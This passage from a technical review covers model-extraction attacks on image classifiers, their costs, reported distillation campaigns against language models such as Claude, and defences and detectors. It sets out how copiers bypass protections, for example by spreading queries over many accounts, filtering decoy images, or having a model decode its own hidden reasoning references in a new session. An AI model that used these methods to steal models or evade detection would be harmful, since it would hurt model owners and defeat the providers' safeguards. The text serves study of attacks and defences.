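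The distinction does little to reassure the owner of an ordinary object classifier, since a competitor can achieve most of its accuracy without the model or its training data. The more important case is a model whose value lies in rare data, such as medical scans or pictures of factory defects. A public generator may produce poorer images of these, which would make the copier depend more on the teacher. Thesia and Suthar say they developed their method for medical and industrial imaging, but they tested it on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects.

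### Conditions that favour the attacker

The main CIFAR-10 results are below. The row for Sanyal and colleagues is the rerun by Beetham and colleagues.

| Method | Teacher returns | Source of images | Queries | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Probabilities | New generator | 30 million | ResNet-20, 92.26% | 89.85% |
| DFME | Probabilities | New generator | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | 88.1% |
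| Liu and colleagues | Probabilities | New generator | 20 million | ResNet-34, 93.0% | 88.5% |
| Dual Students | Probabilities | New generator | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | 91.34% |
| ZOPGA-KD | Output scores | Optimised one by one | 44 million | ResNet-34, 95.31% | 87.97% |
| Dual Students | Top class | New generator | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | 78.72% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Top class | Generator trained on drawn shapes | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | 79.61% |
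| MetaDFME | Top class | New generator | 10 million | ResNet-34, 95.55% | 85.24% |
| Shi and colleagues | Top class | Stable Diffusion | 200,000 | ResNet-34, about 93% | 87.86% |

Several features of these experiments make copying easier than it might be in practice. Beetham and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison for three of them:

| Condition that helps the attacker | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
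|---|---|---|
| The teacher returns probabilities, not just the top class | 91.34% | 78.72% |
| The copier knows how many classes there are (hard labels) | 78.72% | 74.95% |
| The task has 10 classes, not 100 (soft labels) | 91.34% | 45.32% |

In the last row, the teacher's own accuracy also falls, from 95.5% to 77.99%, but this explains only part of the difference. Not knowing the number of classes is a small obstacle by comparison, because the copier can add an output to the student whenever the teacher returns a new label. But for an attack that starts from Stable Diffusion prompts, the copier has to know the names of the classes.

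Small image size probably helps these attacks the most, and its effect has been tested the least. Every row of the main table uses images of 32 by 32 pixels. An image at the usual ImageNet size has 150,528 values, so a random direction would capture 1/49 as much of the squared gradient. Methods that take gradients from a student avoid this problem, but their generators would still have to learn to make large, varied images from the teacher's outputs alone. MAZE, DFME, Dual Students and MetaDFME were tested only on small images. Shi and colleagues tested ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where a student with 1,000 queries reached 69.97% accuracy against the teacher's 92.26%, but the images again came from Stable Diffusion.

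## What theft without data costs, and what deployed systems show

Researchers test query attacks on their own teachers, so 20 million queries take only computing time. A customer of a commercial service would have to pay for every answer. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that model extraction is less of a practical threat than people often claim, because the copier ends up with costs comparable to the owner's.

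### The price of a label

Shafran and colleagues consider theft for economic gain, which succeeds if the copy is about as accurate as the original and costs less than building it honestly. Suppose the owner needs $n$ images, each with a labelling cost $p$ and a collection cost $c$. The attacker needs $n_a$ images, which cost $c_a$ each to collect, and pays the service $p_a$ for each answer. The attack saves money if

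$$n_a\,(p_a + c_a) < n\,(p + c).$$

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the networks.

Their example is CIFAR-10. Anyone can collect pictures of cats and trucks from the internet for almost nothing, so only the labels cost money. Labeling the 60,000 images costs $2,400 at Amazon's price of 4 cents per label, or about $2,000 at Google's prices. DFME, in which a generator searches for images on which teacher and student disagree, used 20 million queries on the same task. Its synthetic images are also free, so compared with paying Amazon for labels, the attack saves money only if the service charges less than 12 cents per thousand answers.

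By the same calculation, a copier who sends only 3,000 relevant images, 5% of the collection, breaks even at 80 cents per answer. Shafran and colleagues consider that well within a reasonable budget. Their own experiments provide two more rows, for copiers who hold a random part of the 50,000 training images and send only those. The teacher's accuracy was 95.54%.

| Images sent to the service | Number | Break-even price per answer | Student's accuracy |
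|---|---|---|---|
| DFME's synthetic images | 20 million | 0.012 cents | 88.1% |
| 10% of the training images | 5,000 | 48 cents | 79.21% |
| 50% of the training images | 25,000 | 9.6 cents | 92.09% |

The figure of 80 cents is therefore too generous to the copier. A student trained on 5,000 real images is already nine points less accurate than DFME's, and one trained on 3,000 would presumably be worse. A copier with 3,000 relevant pictures could also get them labelled legitimately at 4 cents each, for $120. Shafran and colleagues found that a student learns nearly as well from true labels as from the teacher's answers, so a copier with relevant pictures has little reason to pay the service more than 4 cents per answer.

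DFME is more clearly limited by its cost. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per answer, its queries would cost $20,000, more than eight times as much as labelling the whole collection.

### Why relevant images matter so much

A data-free attack has to infer the teacher's behavior on ordinary images from its outputs on strange ones. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that divides a plane along the line $y = \alpha x$. The task involves only points with $x$ between 20 and 80, but the attacker does not know this and may query any $x$ from 0 to 100.

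If the same line continues across the whole range, the attacker has to find only one slope, and any two points are enough. If the boundary follows a different line below 20 and another above 80, each with its own slope and intercept, the attacker has to find five numbers and needs at least six points. With two such lines in each outer region, the attacker has to find nine numbers and needs at least ten points. The part of the boundary that matters is the same in all three cases, but an attacker who cannot tell which part that is has to map all of it.

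Real image classifiers seem to have something in common with the simplest case, since Asano and Saeed's student networks learned to recognise animals and vehicles from crops of a single photograph of a city.

Shafran and colleagues tested how much attackers depend on this by building altered victim models that give misleading answers for images outside the task. An altered model first computes the original teacher's confidence in the image, at a temperature of 2. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the model returns the teacher's real answer. Otherwise, it finds the nearest of 50 reference points, five for each class, to the image's features. Each reference point has a randomly assigned wrong class, and the model returns a typical set of outputs for that class. Similar images therefore tend to get the same wrong class, and the false answers are statistically almost indistinguishable from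 real ones.

The researchers used these models to measure what attackers learn from irrelevant queries, although an owner could alter answers in a similar way as a defence. They gave each attacker some real training images and many other queries, including 20 million for DFME. The false answers lowered the attackers' accuracy, most of all when they had few real images. Some students did worse than ones trained on the real images alone. The effect was weaker in a test with a language classifier, where some of the extra queries were Wikipedia sentences that resembled the real data.

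In another set of experiments, the CIFAR-10 teacher gave its ordinary answers. Shafran and colleagues limited the attacker to as many queries as there were training images, and varied how many of these were real training images. The table shows some of the results:

| Share of real training images | Rest of the queries | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
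| 1% | House numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 10% | Random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

With soft labels, replacing noise with images of house numbers raised accuracy by 28 points, and replacing a tenth of the noise with real images raised it by 35. When half of the queries were real training images, adding other images improved accuracy by at most 1.4%. Having relevant images matters more than choosing the other queries well, at least with about this many queries.

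Shafran and colleagues conclude that for an attacker with relevant images, the teacher is only a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the attacker could buy elsewhere. The conclusion doesn't extend to a copier who has only synthetic images. Soft labels added 21 points when almost all the images were noise. In *Dream Distillation*, a student trained on the dreams reached 44% without the teacher and 88.5% with it. Human labellers could not have replaced the teacher, because many of the dreams show nothing a person would recognise.

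The paper's estimate of how rarely a random image is relevant is less convincing. Shafran and colleagues count an image as relevant if the teacher's confidence in its label exceeds 90%, and put the chance at 0.00001% for CIFAR-10. But they calculated this at a temperature of 2, and at the usual temperature of 1, 59% of random images pass the same test. Confidence is also a poor measure of relevance, since Yin and colleagues found that images that look like noise can get high confidence from a teacher but be almost useless for training a student.

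### Where copying is cheaper

The CIFAR-10 calculation assumes that pictures and labels are cheap. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that medical data will probably cost more to collect and label, so another company's model may sometimes be the cheapest source of labels. If a specialist charges $5 to label each of 60,000 scans, honest labelling costs $300,000, and an attack that uses 20 million queries saves money at any price below 1.5 cents per query. That limit is 125 times the one for CIFAR-10. However, researchers have tested the attack mainly on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so it might need far more queries to copy a medical classifier.

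Later attacks also need fewer queries. Shi and colleagues, who generated their images with Stable Diffusion, used 200,000 queries to train a student to 87.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as DFME's student. The lower query count raises the break-even price a hundredfold, to 1.2 cents per query.

That result both supports and weakens Shafran and colleagues' argument. They argue that relevant images matter more than clever queries, and Stable Diffusion is in effect a ready supply of relevant images. But they also conclude that a copier cannot reduce both data and queries unless irrelevant images are informative, and a public generator allows both reductions for ordinary objects.

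Shafran and colleagues consider only accuracy, but an attacker doing reconnaissance needs a copy that shares the teacher's mistakes. True labels bought from a labelling service can't provide this, however cheap they are.

Someone who has the model file pays only for the computing time to get answers from it. Fang, Mo and colleagues made 140,000 ImageNet-size images from a teacher's weights in 6.28 GPU-hours. If a GPU costs $2 per hour, that comes to about $13, which is too little to deter anyone. Labelling 1.2 million ImageNet photographs at 4 cents each would cost $48,000, but the two datasets are not equivalent, since the student trained on the synthetic images reached only 68.61% accuracy.

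### Model files on phones

An app that runs a classifier on the phone gives every customer a copy of the model. Encryption can protect the file in storage, but the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them. Truong and colleagues point out that even an attacker who never obtains the weights can usually query the model for free.

The contents of the file matter too, because DeepInversion needs the stored batch-norm statistics. Software that prepares a network for a phone often merges batch normalisation into the preceding convolution to save computation. Suppose a channel has weights $w$, a stored mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$. For an input $x$, the convolution and the normalisation together compute

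$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta \;=\; \Big(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,w\Big)\cdot x+\Big(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\Big).$$

(This omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The exported file needs only the new weights in the first bracket and the new constant in the second.

Nobody can recover the original mean and variance from the merged weight and constant alone. For example, a channel with a single weight of 2, a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0.5 merges to a weight of 1 and a constant of −1. So does a channel with a single weight of 1, a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1, a scale of 1 and no shift.

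Not every normalisation layer can merge this way. In WRN-40-4, the teacher in *Dream Distillation*, about half of them directly follow an addition that joins two paths through the network, rather than a convolution. One of these is the last normalisation layer before pooling, and He and colleagues found that statistics from the deepest layers are the most useful for inversion. Export software can reduce such a layer to one multiplication and one addition per channel, which also hides the mean and variance, or it can keep all four original numbers. An owner who wants to remove the statistics therefore has to check the exported file.

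Removing the stored batch-normalization statistics is only a modest obstacle to copying, since some methods, such as Micaelli and Storkey's, never use them. A copier who has some relevant images can also estimate the statistics by running those images through the network. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, estimates from 100 real images worked almost as well as the stored values.

### Distillation campaigns against language models

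AI companies have reported large-scale copying of their deployed systems, but the copied systems were language models, not image classifiers. The copier sends text prompts and trains another model on the answers.

In a February 2026 memo to the US House select committee on China, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of US laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). In passages quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood named Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have accused Chinese firms of such attacks.

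Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own model, Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* covers later and mostly larger campaigns.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | over 13 million |
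| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

Many of these campaigns tried to obtain Claude's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, making Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. Claude returns a coded reference to its raw reasoning instead of the text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to convert it back to text.

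The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). None of the three firms accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

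Anthropic identified the firms from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It says industry partners who saw the same activity confirmed some cases. Outsiders can't easily check most of these records. Anthropic also has a stake, since it sells the model in question and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on chips.

The US government has made similar accusations. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo about distillation campaigns. ASIS International reports that the memo singled out China. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad), and wrote that the Chinese government was probably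 aware of the campaigns. They advised US companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

The advisory gives some official support to the companies' claims, but parts of it are careless. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 first came out.

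Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China responded by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. By mid-October, the US government had not put any of the firms on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, over these allegations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, adds that the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive new policy on distillation either.

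Technical measures may have had more effect so far. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. That estimate would not include harvesting that Anthropic fails to detect.

### What the campaigns imply for image classifiers

The campaigns make the large query budgets of the image experiments look more realistic. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day, according to Anthropic. At that rate, DFME's 20 million queries would take about a week. But a CIFAR-10 classifier returns only ten numbers per query, which is much less information than a language model can give in pages of reasoning.

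Copiers don't always pay the list price, which complicates the cost calculation. Anthropic describes copiers using legitimate companies' stolen credentials, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. A break-even price of 12 cents per thousand answers matters little to a copier whose use is billed to another company.

The campaigns do, however, support Shafran and colleagues on the importance of relevant inputs. Several of the accused firms had a ready supply of realistic requests from their own customers. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data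 vendors, so it did not have to query Claude for those exchanges.

None of these firms needed Anthropic's training data, but this is weak evidence about data-free copying of images, because the firms already had language models and could write prompts or collect them from users. The risk is different for a classifier of rare medical scans, because a copier may have no similar scans to send and would have to synthesise them.

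The reported campaigns used written prompts, not inverted images. Anthropic lists computer vision among Moonshot's targets in February, but the technique it describes is sending many repetitive, carefully worded requests. Zhao and colleagues open their survey with real-world examples that do not involve inverted images either. The examples include attackers who reconstructed financial prediction models from queries, and a 35-million-dollar voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates. The fraud may not have involved model extraction in the usual sense, since a criminal can clone a voice from recordings.

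None of these accounts includes a confirmed theft by image inversion, perhaps partly because thieves have easier options. Someone with the weights can run the original model, and a customer of an ordinary object classifier can send it public photographs. The owner might also never discover such a theft, because a thief with a stolen file can invert images on a private computer. The evidence that the method works comes from researchers who copied models they already controlled.

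## Tests of defences

An owner can defend a network by training it so that students learn badly from it, altering the answers customers receive, watching for suspicious queries, or collecting evidence that could later expose a copy. Zhao and colleagues describe this field as fragmented and stress the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful. Researchers tend to test a new defence against older attacks, which were not designed to overcome it. A defence is much more convincing if it still works after the attacker adapts to it.

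### Teachers that mislead their students

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, train what they call a Nasty Teacher, which classifies images well but misleads students that imitate its probabilities. The owner first trains an ordinary network $A$ and freezes it. A second network $T$, usually of the same design, then minimises

$$L=\sum_x \Big(\mathrm{CE}\big(T(x),y\big)-\omega\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_\tau(x)\,\Vert\,A_\tau(x)\big)\Big).$$

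The cross-entropy with the true label $y$ keeps $T$ accurate. The KL term has a minus sign, so training pushes $T$'s probabilities away from $A$'s at temperature $\tau$. The factor $\omega$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose $T$ gives a photograph of a cat the same logits as $A$, except that the logits for dog and truck are swapped. The cross-entropy stays the same and the KL divergence rises, so the loss falls. $T$ still answers "cat" as confidently as $A$, but a student trained on its soft label learns that cats look more like trucks than like dogs.

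Honest users lose little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 teacher's accuracy fell from 95.13% to 94.56%, and the largest drop in the main tests was 2.6 points, on Tiny ImageNet. The damage to students varied widely. With real training images, a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 lost only two points compared with distillation from an ordinary teacher, while a small MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.11% to 3.45%.

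Ma and colleagues also tested data-free copying with the generator from *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*. The student reached 86.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.49% from an ordinary teacher, and 65.67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.06%. These copies are worse but still usable. They describe the students as seeing only the teacher's probabilities, but training this generator also requires gradients through the teacher, so the test applies to a copier who has the teacher's weights.

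The Nasty Teacher's activations just before the last layer separate the classes about as well as an ordinary network's, and Ma and colleagues conclude that their training method mainly changes the last layer. A copier who has the model file therefore probably still has the features that *Dream Distillation* inverted.

A year later, in *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) largely undid the defence for copiers who have real images. One of their two methods softens the teacher's answers so that the false similarities stand out less. The other averages the outputs of several related networks so that the false similarities partly cancel out. The table shows results for the averaging method with a ResNet-18 teacher.

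| Student | True labels only | Ordinary teacher | Nasty Teacher | Nasty Teacher, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 89.58% | 89.30% | 31.73% | 90.48% |
| ShuffleNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 91.03% | 91.17% | 79.73% | 91.93% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 68.90% | 72.75% | 3.15% | 71.06% |
| ShuffleNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 75.23% |

The student would have reached 68.90% from the true labels alone, so the rise from 3.15% to 71.06% overstates what it gained from the teacher. The extra 2.16 points are a little over half of what an ordinary teacher adds. But recovery does not require true labels. With unlabelled CIFAR-100 images, softening raised the ShuffleNetV2 student from 64.41% to 74.17%, about what it reaches with an ordinary teacher and labels.

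Without real images, the recovery was much weaker. Three students' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 16.38% to 26.03%, from 41.79% to 52.96%, and from 70.04% to 76.29%. Jandial and colleagues give no results for the same students with an ordinary teacher, so how much of the damage they repaired is unknown. Keeping the training images secret seems to help the owner here, since the defence holds up better against a copier who has only synthetic images.

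Jandial and colleagues also turned their method into a stronger defence. It cut the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.12%, but lowered the teacher's from 95.09% to 92.99%.

### Decoy images

*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* examines a defence that interferes with the synthetic images themselves. The owner trains the network on its real task and also on a second collection, which serves as a decoy. For a classifier of everyday objects, the decoys might be handwritten digits. The loss is

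$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} - \min\big(1,\ \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{out}}\, L_{\mathrm{feat}}\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{out}}$ measures how much the network's outputs differ between real and decoy images, and $L_{\mathrm{feat}}$ does the same for its internal features. The network learns to classify the real images normally and usually puts all the decoys in a single class.

The decoys mislead data-free distillation in two ways. The teacher's batch-norm statistics come from batches that mix real images and decoys, so images synthesized to match those statistics are also a mix. And a generator that looks for images on which student and teacher disagree moves towards the decoys, because a student that has learned only the real task disagrees with the teacher most strongly there. The student then spends much of its training learning how the teacher responds to decoys, which doesn't help it with the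 real task.

The same study also developed a way to bypass the defence. The teacher's answers on decoys are unusually hard to change by slightly altering the images, so the copier can filter out decoy-like images and train only on useful ones. The table includes DFQ, which combines a search for disagreement with batch-norm matching.

| Real task and decoys | Copying method | Teacher | Student | Student, with filtering |
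|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 decoys | Contrastive inversion | 93.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 decoys | DFQ | 93.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with digit decoys | NAYER | 91.1% | 49.4% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with digit decoys | DFQ | 91.1% | 57.4% | 70.1% |

On house numbers, the defence made one method perform worse than guessing but barely affected another, and filtering removed nearly all the protection. On CIFAR-10, the filtered students still trailed the teacher by 20 to 30 points. The filter needs the teacher's gradients, so a customer with only query access could not use it in this form. In a separate test with query-based attacks on house-number classifiers, some copies learned almost nothing.

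How much the defence harms honest users depends on the decoys. Handwritten digits do little harm as decoys for an object classifier, because few customers will send it digits. But the study also used STL-10, a collection of photographs with the same kinds of labels as CIFAR-10. One teacher defended this way scored 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on STL-10, so a customer whose photographs came from a slightly different source could get mostly wrong answers.

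### Rounding, hiding and perturbing the answers

A service can also reveal less of its network's output without changing the network. *ES Attack* (2020) tested two such defences against a copier who has no images. The service either rounded its probabilities to two decimals or returned only the top class with its probability. The copier draws random sets of class probabilities, adjusts noise until the student produces them, and then asks the teacher to label the resulting images. On CIFAR-10 this took about 750 million queries. When the service returned only the top class, the copier spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

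| Task | Teacher | Copy, full probabilities | Copy, two decimals | Copy, top class and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.94% | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.93% | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| MNIST | 99.10% | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 95.67% | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

Rounding should not help a copier, so the gain of almost five points on MNIST suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The 11-point loss on CIFAR-10 is more believable, since Beetham and colleagues found a similar loss with hard labels. Rounding may have so little effect because many of the synthetic images are ambiguous by design, and two decimals are enough to describe an ambiguous answer. Honest users lose almost nothing from rounding, but they lose more when all classes except the top one are hidden, for example if a doctor wants to know the second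 most likely diagnosis.

Perturbation defences deliberately change the probabilities. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared several such defences with their own. They allowed the perturbation defences to change the probabilities in each answer by up to 1 in total, enough to move half of the probability to other classes. The soft-label attack was DFME, with 20 million queries, and the hard-label attack was Sanyal and colleagues' method, with 8 million. The teacher was a ResNet-34 and the student a ResNet-18.

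| Defence (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy for honest users | Copy from soft labels | Copy from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.91% | 87.36% | 84.67% |
| Random perturbation | 93.98% | 84.28% | 84.02% |
| GRAD (perturbation aimed at the copier's gradients) | 94.65% | 79.33% | 84.28% |
| ACT (strongest earlier defence in this test) | 94.31% | 46.57% | 73.93% |
| MISLEADER | 95.46% | 40.70% | 71.04% |

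Even large perturbations did little against DFME and almost nothing against the hard-label attack, because the top class usually stayed the same. Accuracy doesn't fully measure the harm to honest users, who may use the probabilities to decide how much to trust an answer.

### An ensemble trained to resist imitation

MISLEADER replaces the original teacher with new networks that learn to be hard to copy. Let $t$ be the original teacher, $d$ a network that will answer customers in its place, and $s$ a simulated copy. Training solves

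$$\min_d \max_s\ \Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\ell\big(t(x),d(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \tilde P}\,\ell\big(s(x),d(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first loss $\ell$ keeps $d$ close to the teacher on real training images, $P$. The second measures how badly the simulated copy imitates $d$. Because of the minus sign, maximising over $s$ makes the copy as good as possible, and $d$ then changes to make imitation harder. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the owner will risk to make copying harder. An owner cannot know what images a thief will send, so Cheng and colleagues use $\tilde P$, a set of cropped, flipped, distorted and recoloured training images.

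This defence averages the probabilities from three networks of different designs, each trained this way. In tests against single defended networks, copies did best when the student had the same design as the network it was copying, and no student can exactly match a mixture of designs. The service has to run three networks for every query, but honest users get slightly better accuracy than before, as often happens with ensembles.

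Cheng and colleagues also prove a bound for data-free attacks. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of the copier's synthetic images. The Wasserstein distance $W_1(P,P_g)$ is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the real images to turn their distribution into the synthetic one. If the outputs of teacher and student change by at most $K$ times the distance an image moves, and the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in each output, then

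$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(t,s)-\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\,\ell(t,s)\Big|\le 2\rho K\,W_1(P,P_g).$$

The MISLEADER paper argues that the ensemble may push the synthetic images further from the real ones, which would make copying harder. But the inequality only sets an upper limit on the gap between the student's losses on synthetic and real images. With $\rho=1$, $K=2$ and a distance of 0.5, a student with a loss of 0.1 on synthetic images has a loss of at most 2.1 on real ones, and it could still be 0.1. The bound therefore allows a bad copy but doesn't guarantee one, so the case for MISLEADER depends on the experiments.

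MISLEADER is strong against DFME, which uses the teacher's probabilities. It cut the student's accuracy from 87.36% to 40.70% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.72% to 15.28% on CIFAR-100. But anyone who receives probabilities also receives the top class, and the hard-label attack, which uses only that class, still produced copies with 71.04% and 55.82% accuracy. MISLEADER lowered that attack's accuracy by about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100, which is a better guide to the protection it offers. DFME's results also vary widely between studies even without a defence, so a defence that disrupts it might do less against a more stable method. Cheng and colleagues leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

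### Spotting the queries

A provider may be able to detect copying from the images a customer sends. The detector in *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance from each new image to the nearest stored image from the same customer that the teacher put in the same class. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacks of the time produced spikes in the distribution because they mixed a few real pictures with artificial variations at controlled distances.

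After 100 distances, PRADA sorts them as $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$ and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean and the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected in a normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 for normal data, and the detector raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

On an MNIST classifier with a threshold of 0.96, the PRADA detector caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one attack. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack and kept false alarms to 0.1%, except when simulated cars photographed the same sign repeatedly as they approached it, which set off many false alarms. The detector also has to store between 1 and 30 MB per customer.

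Juuti and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows the method and its threshold. To hide the attack among harmless-looking queries, the attacker would have to add at least 3 to 10 times as many queries as the attack itself uses, and several simple ways of generating these extra queries failed. But PRADA examines each customer separately, so an attacker with enough accounts can avoid it. This is a serious weakness in practice, since Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the copying campaigns against Claude.

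*ES Attack* sent 300,000 purely synthetic images to an MNIST classifier, and PRADA flagged none in about 33 hours of processing. The study suggests that images that start from the same random noise lie too close together for PRADA to detect. Juuti and colleagues had also counted random noise as harmless traffic when they measured false alarms, so a detector with their thresholds would naturally let similar queries through. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that malicious queries still score lower than benign ones on the Shapiro–Wilk test, but only slightly.

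Images from a diffusion model look ordinary because they are plausible pictures from the start, so the distances between them resemble those between a customer's photographs. When Thesia and Suthar used PRADA against DiMEx, their attack based on Stable Diffusion, the attack's success rate fell only from 84.9% to 61.2%.

Their own detector makes two checks. The first compares the main network's prediction with those of several small networks, each trained on part of the data, and flags an image if too few of them agree. The second measures whether successive queries move in the same direction. If $h_t$ is the main network's feature vector for query $t$, then $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$ is the step from the previous query, and the detector averages the cosine between successive steps. The cosine is near 1 for a search that keeps moving in one direction, and near −1 when a customer sends images of a cat,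 a truck and then another cat, because the features move away and back again.

Thesia and Suthar say that ordinary traffic averages about zero, like a random walk. For independent queries the average should be closer to −0.5, because each query is the end of one step and the start of the next. This error shouldn't break the detector, since it means the gap between ordinary customers and attackers is larger than they assumed.

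| Defence (CIFAR-10) | Attack success | Accuracy lost by honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1 points | 45.1 ms |
| Agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 13.8 ms |
| Direction check only | 41.2% | 0.5 points | 12.9 ms |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4 points | 14.2 ms |

The reduction to 21.6% is large, and the detector is fast. But Thesia and Suthar designed it around the behaviour of their own attack and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. It also isn't clear whether "success" means agreement between copy and teacher or something else. The direction check assumes that one customer sends the queries in the order of the search, so, like PRADA, it may have trouble when an attacker splits them among several accounts. It might also flag legitimate customers, since the images from a car approaching a road sign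 could change steadily in one direction too.

### Proving a theft afterwards

Owners who accept that they cannot prevent copying may try to prove it later. A watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner trains into the network, such as a particular wrong answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. A fingerprint is a peculiarity that the network already has. In both cases the owner tests a suspected copy for the same behaviour.

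A student learns only from the teacher's answers to the images it sees, so it may never learn a watermark whose secret pattern is absent from the synthetic images. Thesia and Suthar say that distillation often removes fragile watermarks, and mention newer designs that tie the watermark to the main task.

The study of non-transferable teachers offers some indirect evidence about watermarks. The patterns in its CIFAR-10 classifiers were planted as an attack, but a watermark can work the same way. One student trained with DFQ was 72.3% accurate on ordinary images and gave the planted answer to every image with the pattern. When the copier filtered the synthetic images and trained the student to differ from the teacher on the suspicious ones, the student gave the planted answer only 11.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 62.1%.

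A planted behaviour can survive distillation without data, although a copier who expects it may be able to remove most of it, with some drawback. The teachers in this experiment had been trained specifically to treat the pattern as a separate kind of image, which draws the generator towards it, so an ordinary watermark might not survive as well. Some other students also gave the planted answer every time but were only 10% accurate. They probably gave the same answer to every image, which an owner could not use as proof of copying.

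Fingerprints based on decision boundaries seem more promising. Micaelli and Storkey trained a student on synthetic images, and it matched its teacher more closely on altered photographs than a student distilled on real data did. If that is typical, copying without data might preserve these fingerprints unusually well, though they did not test this.

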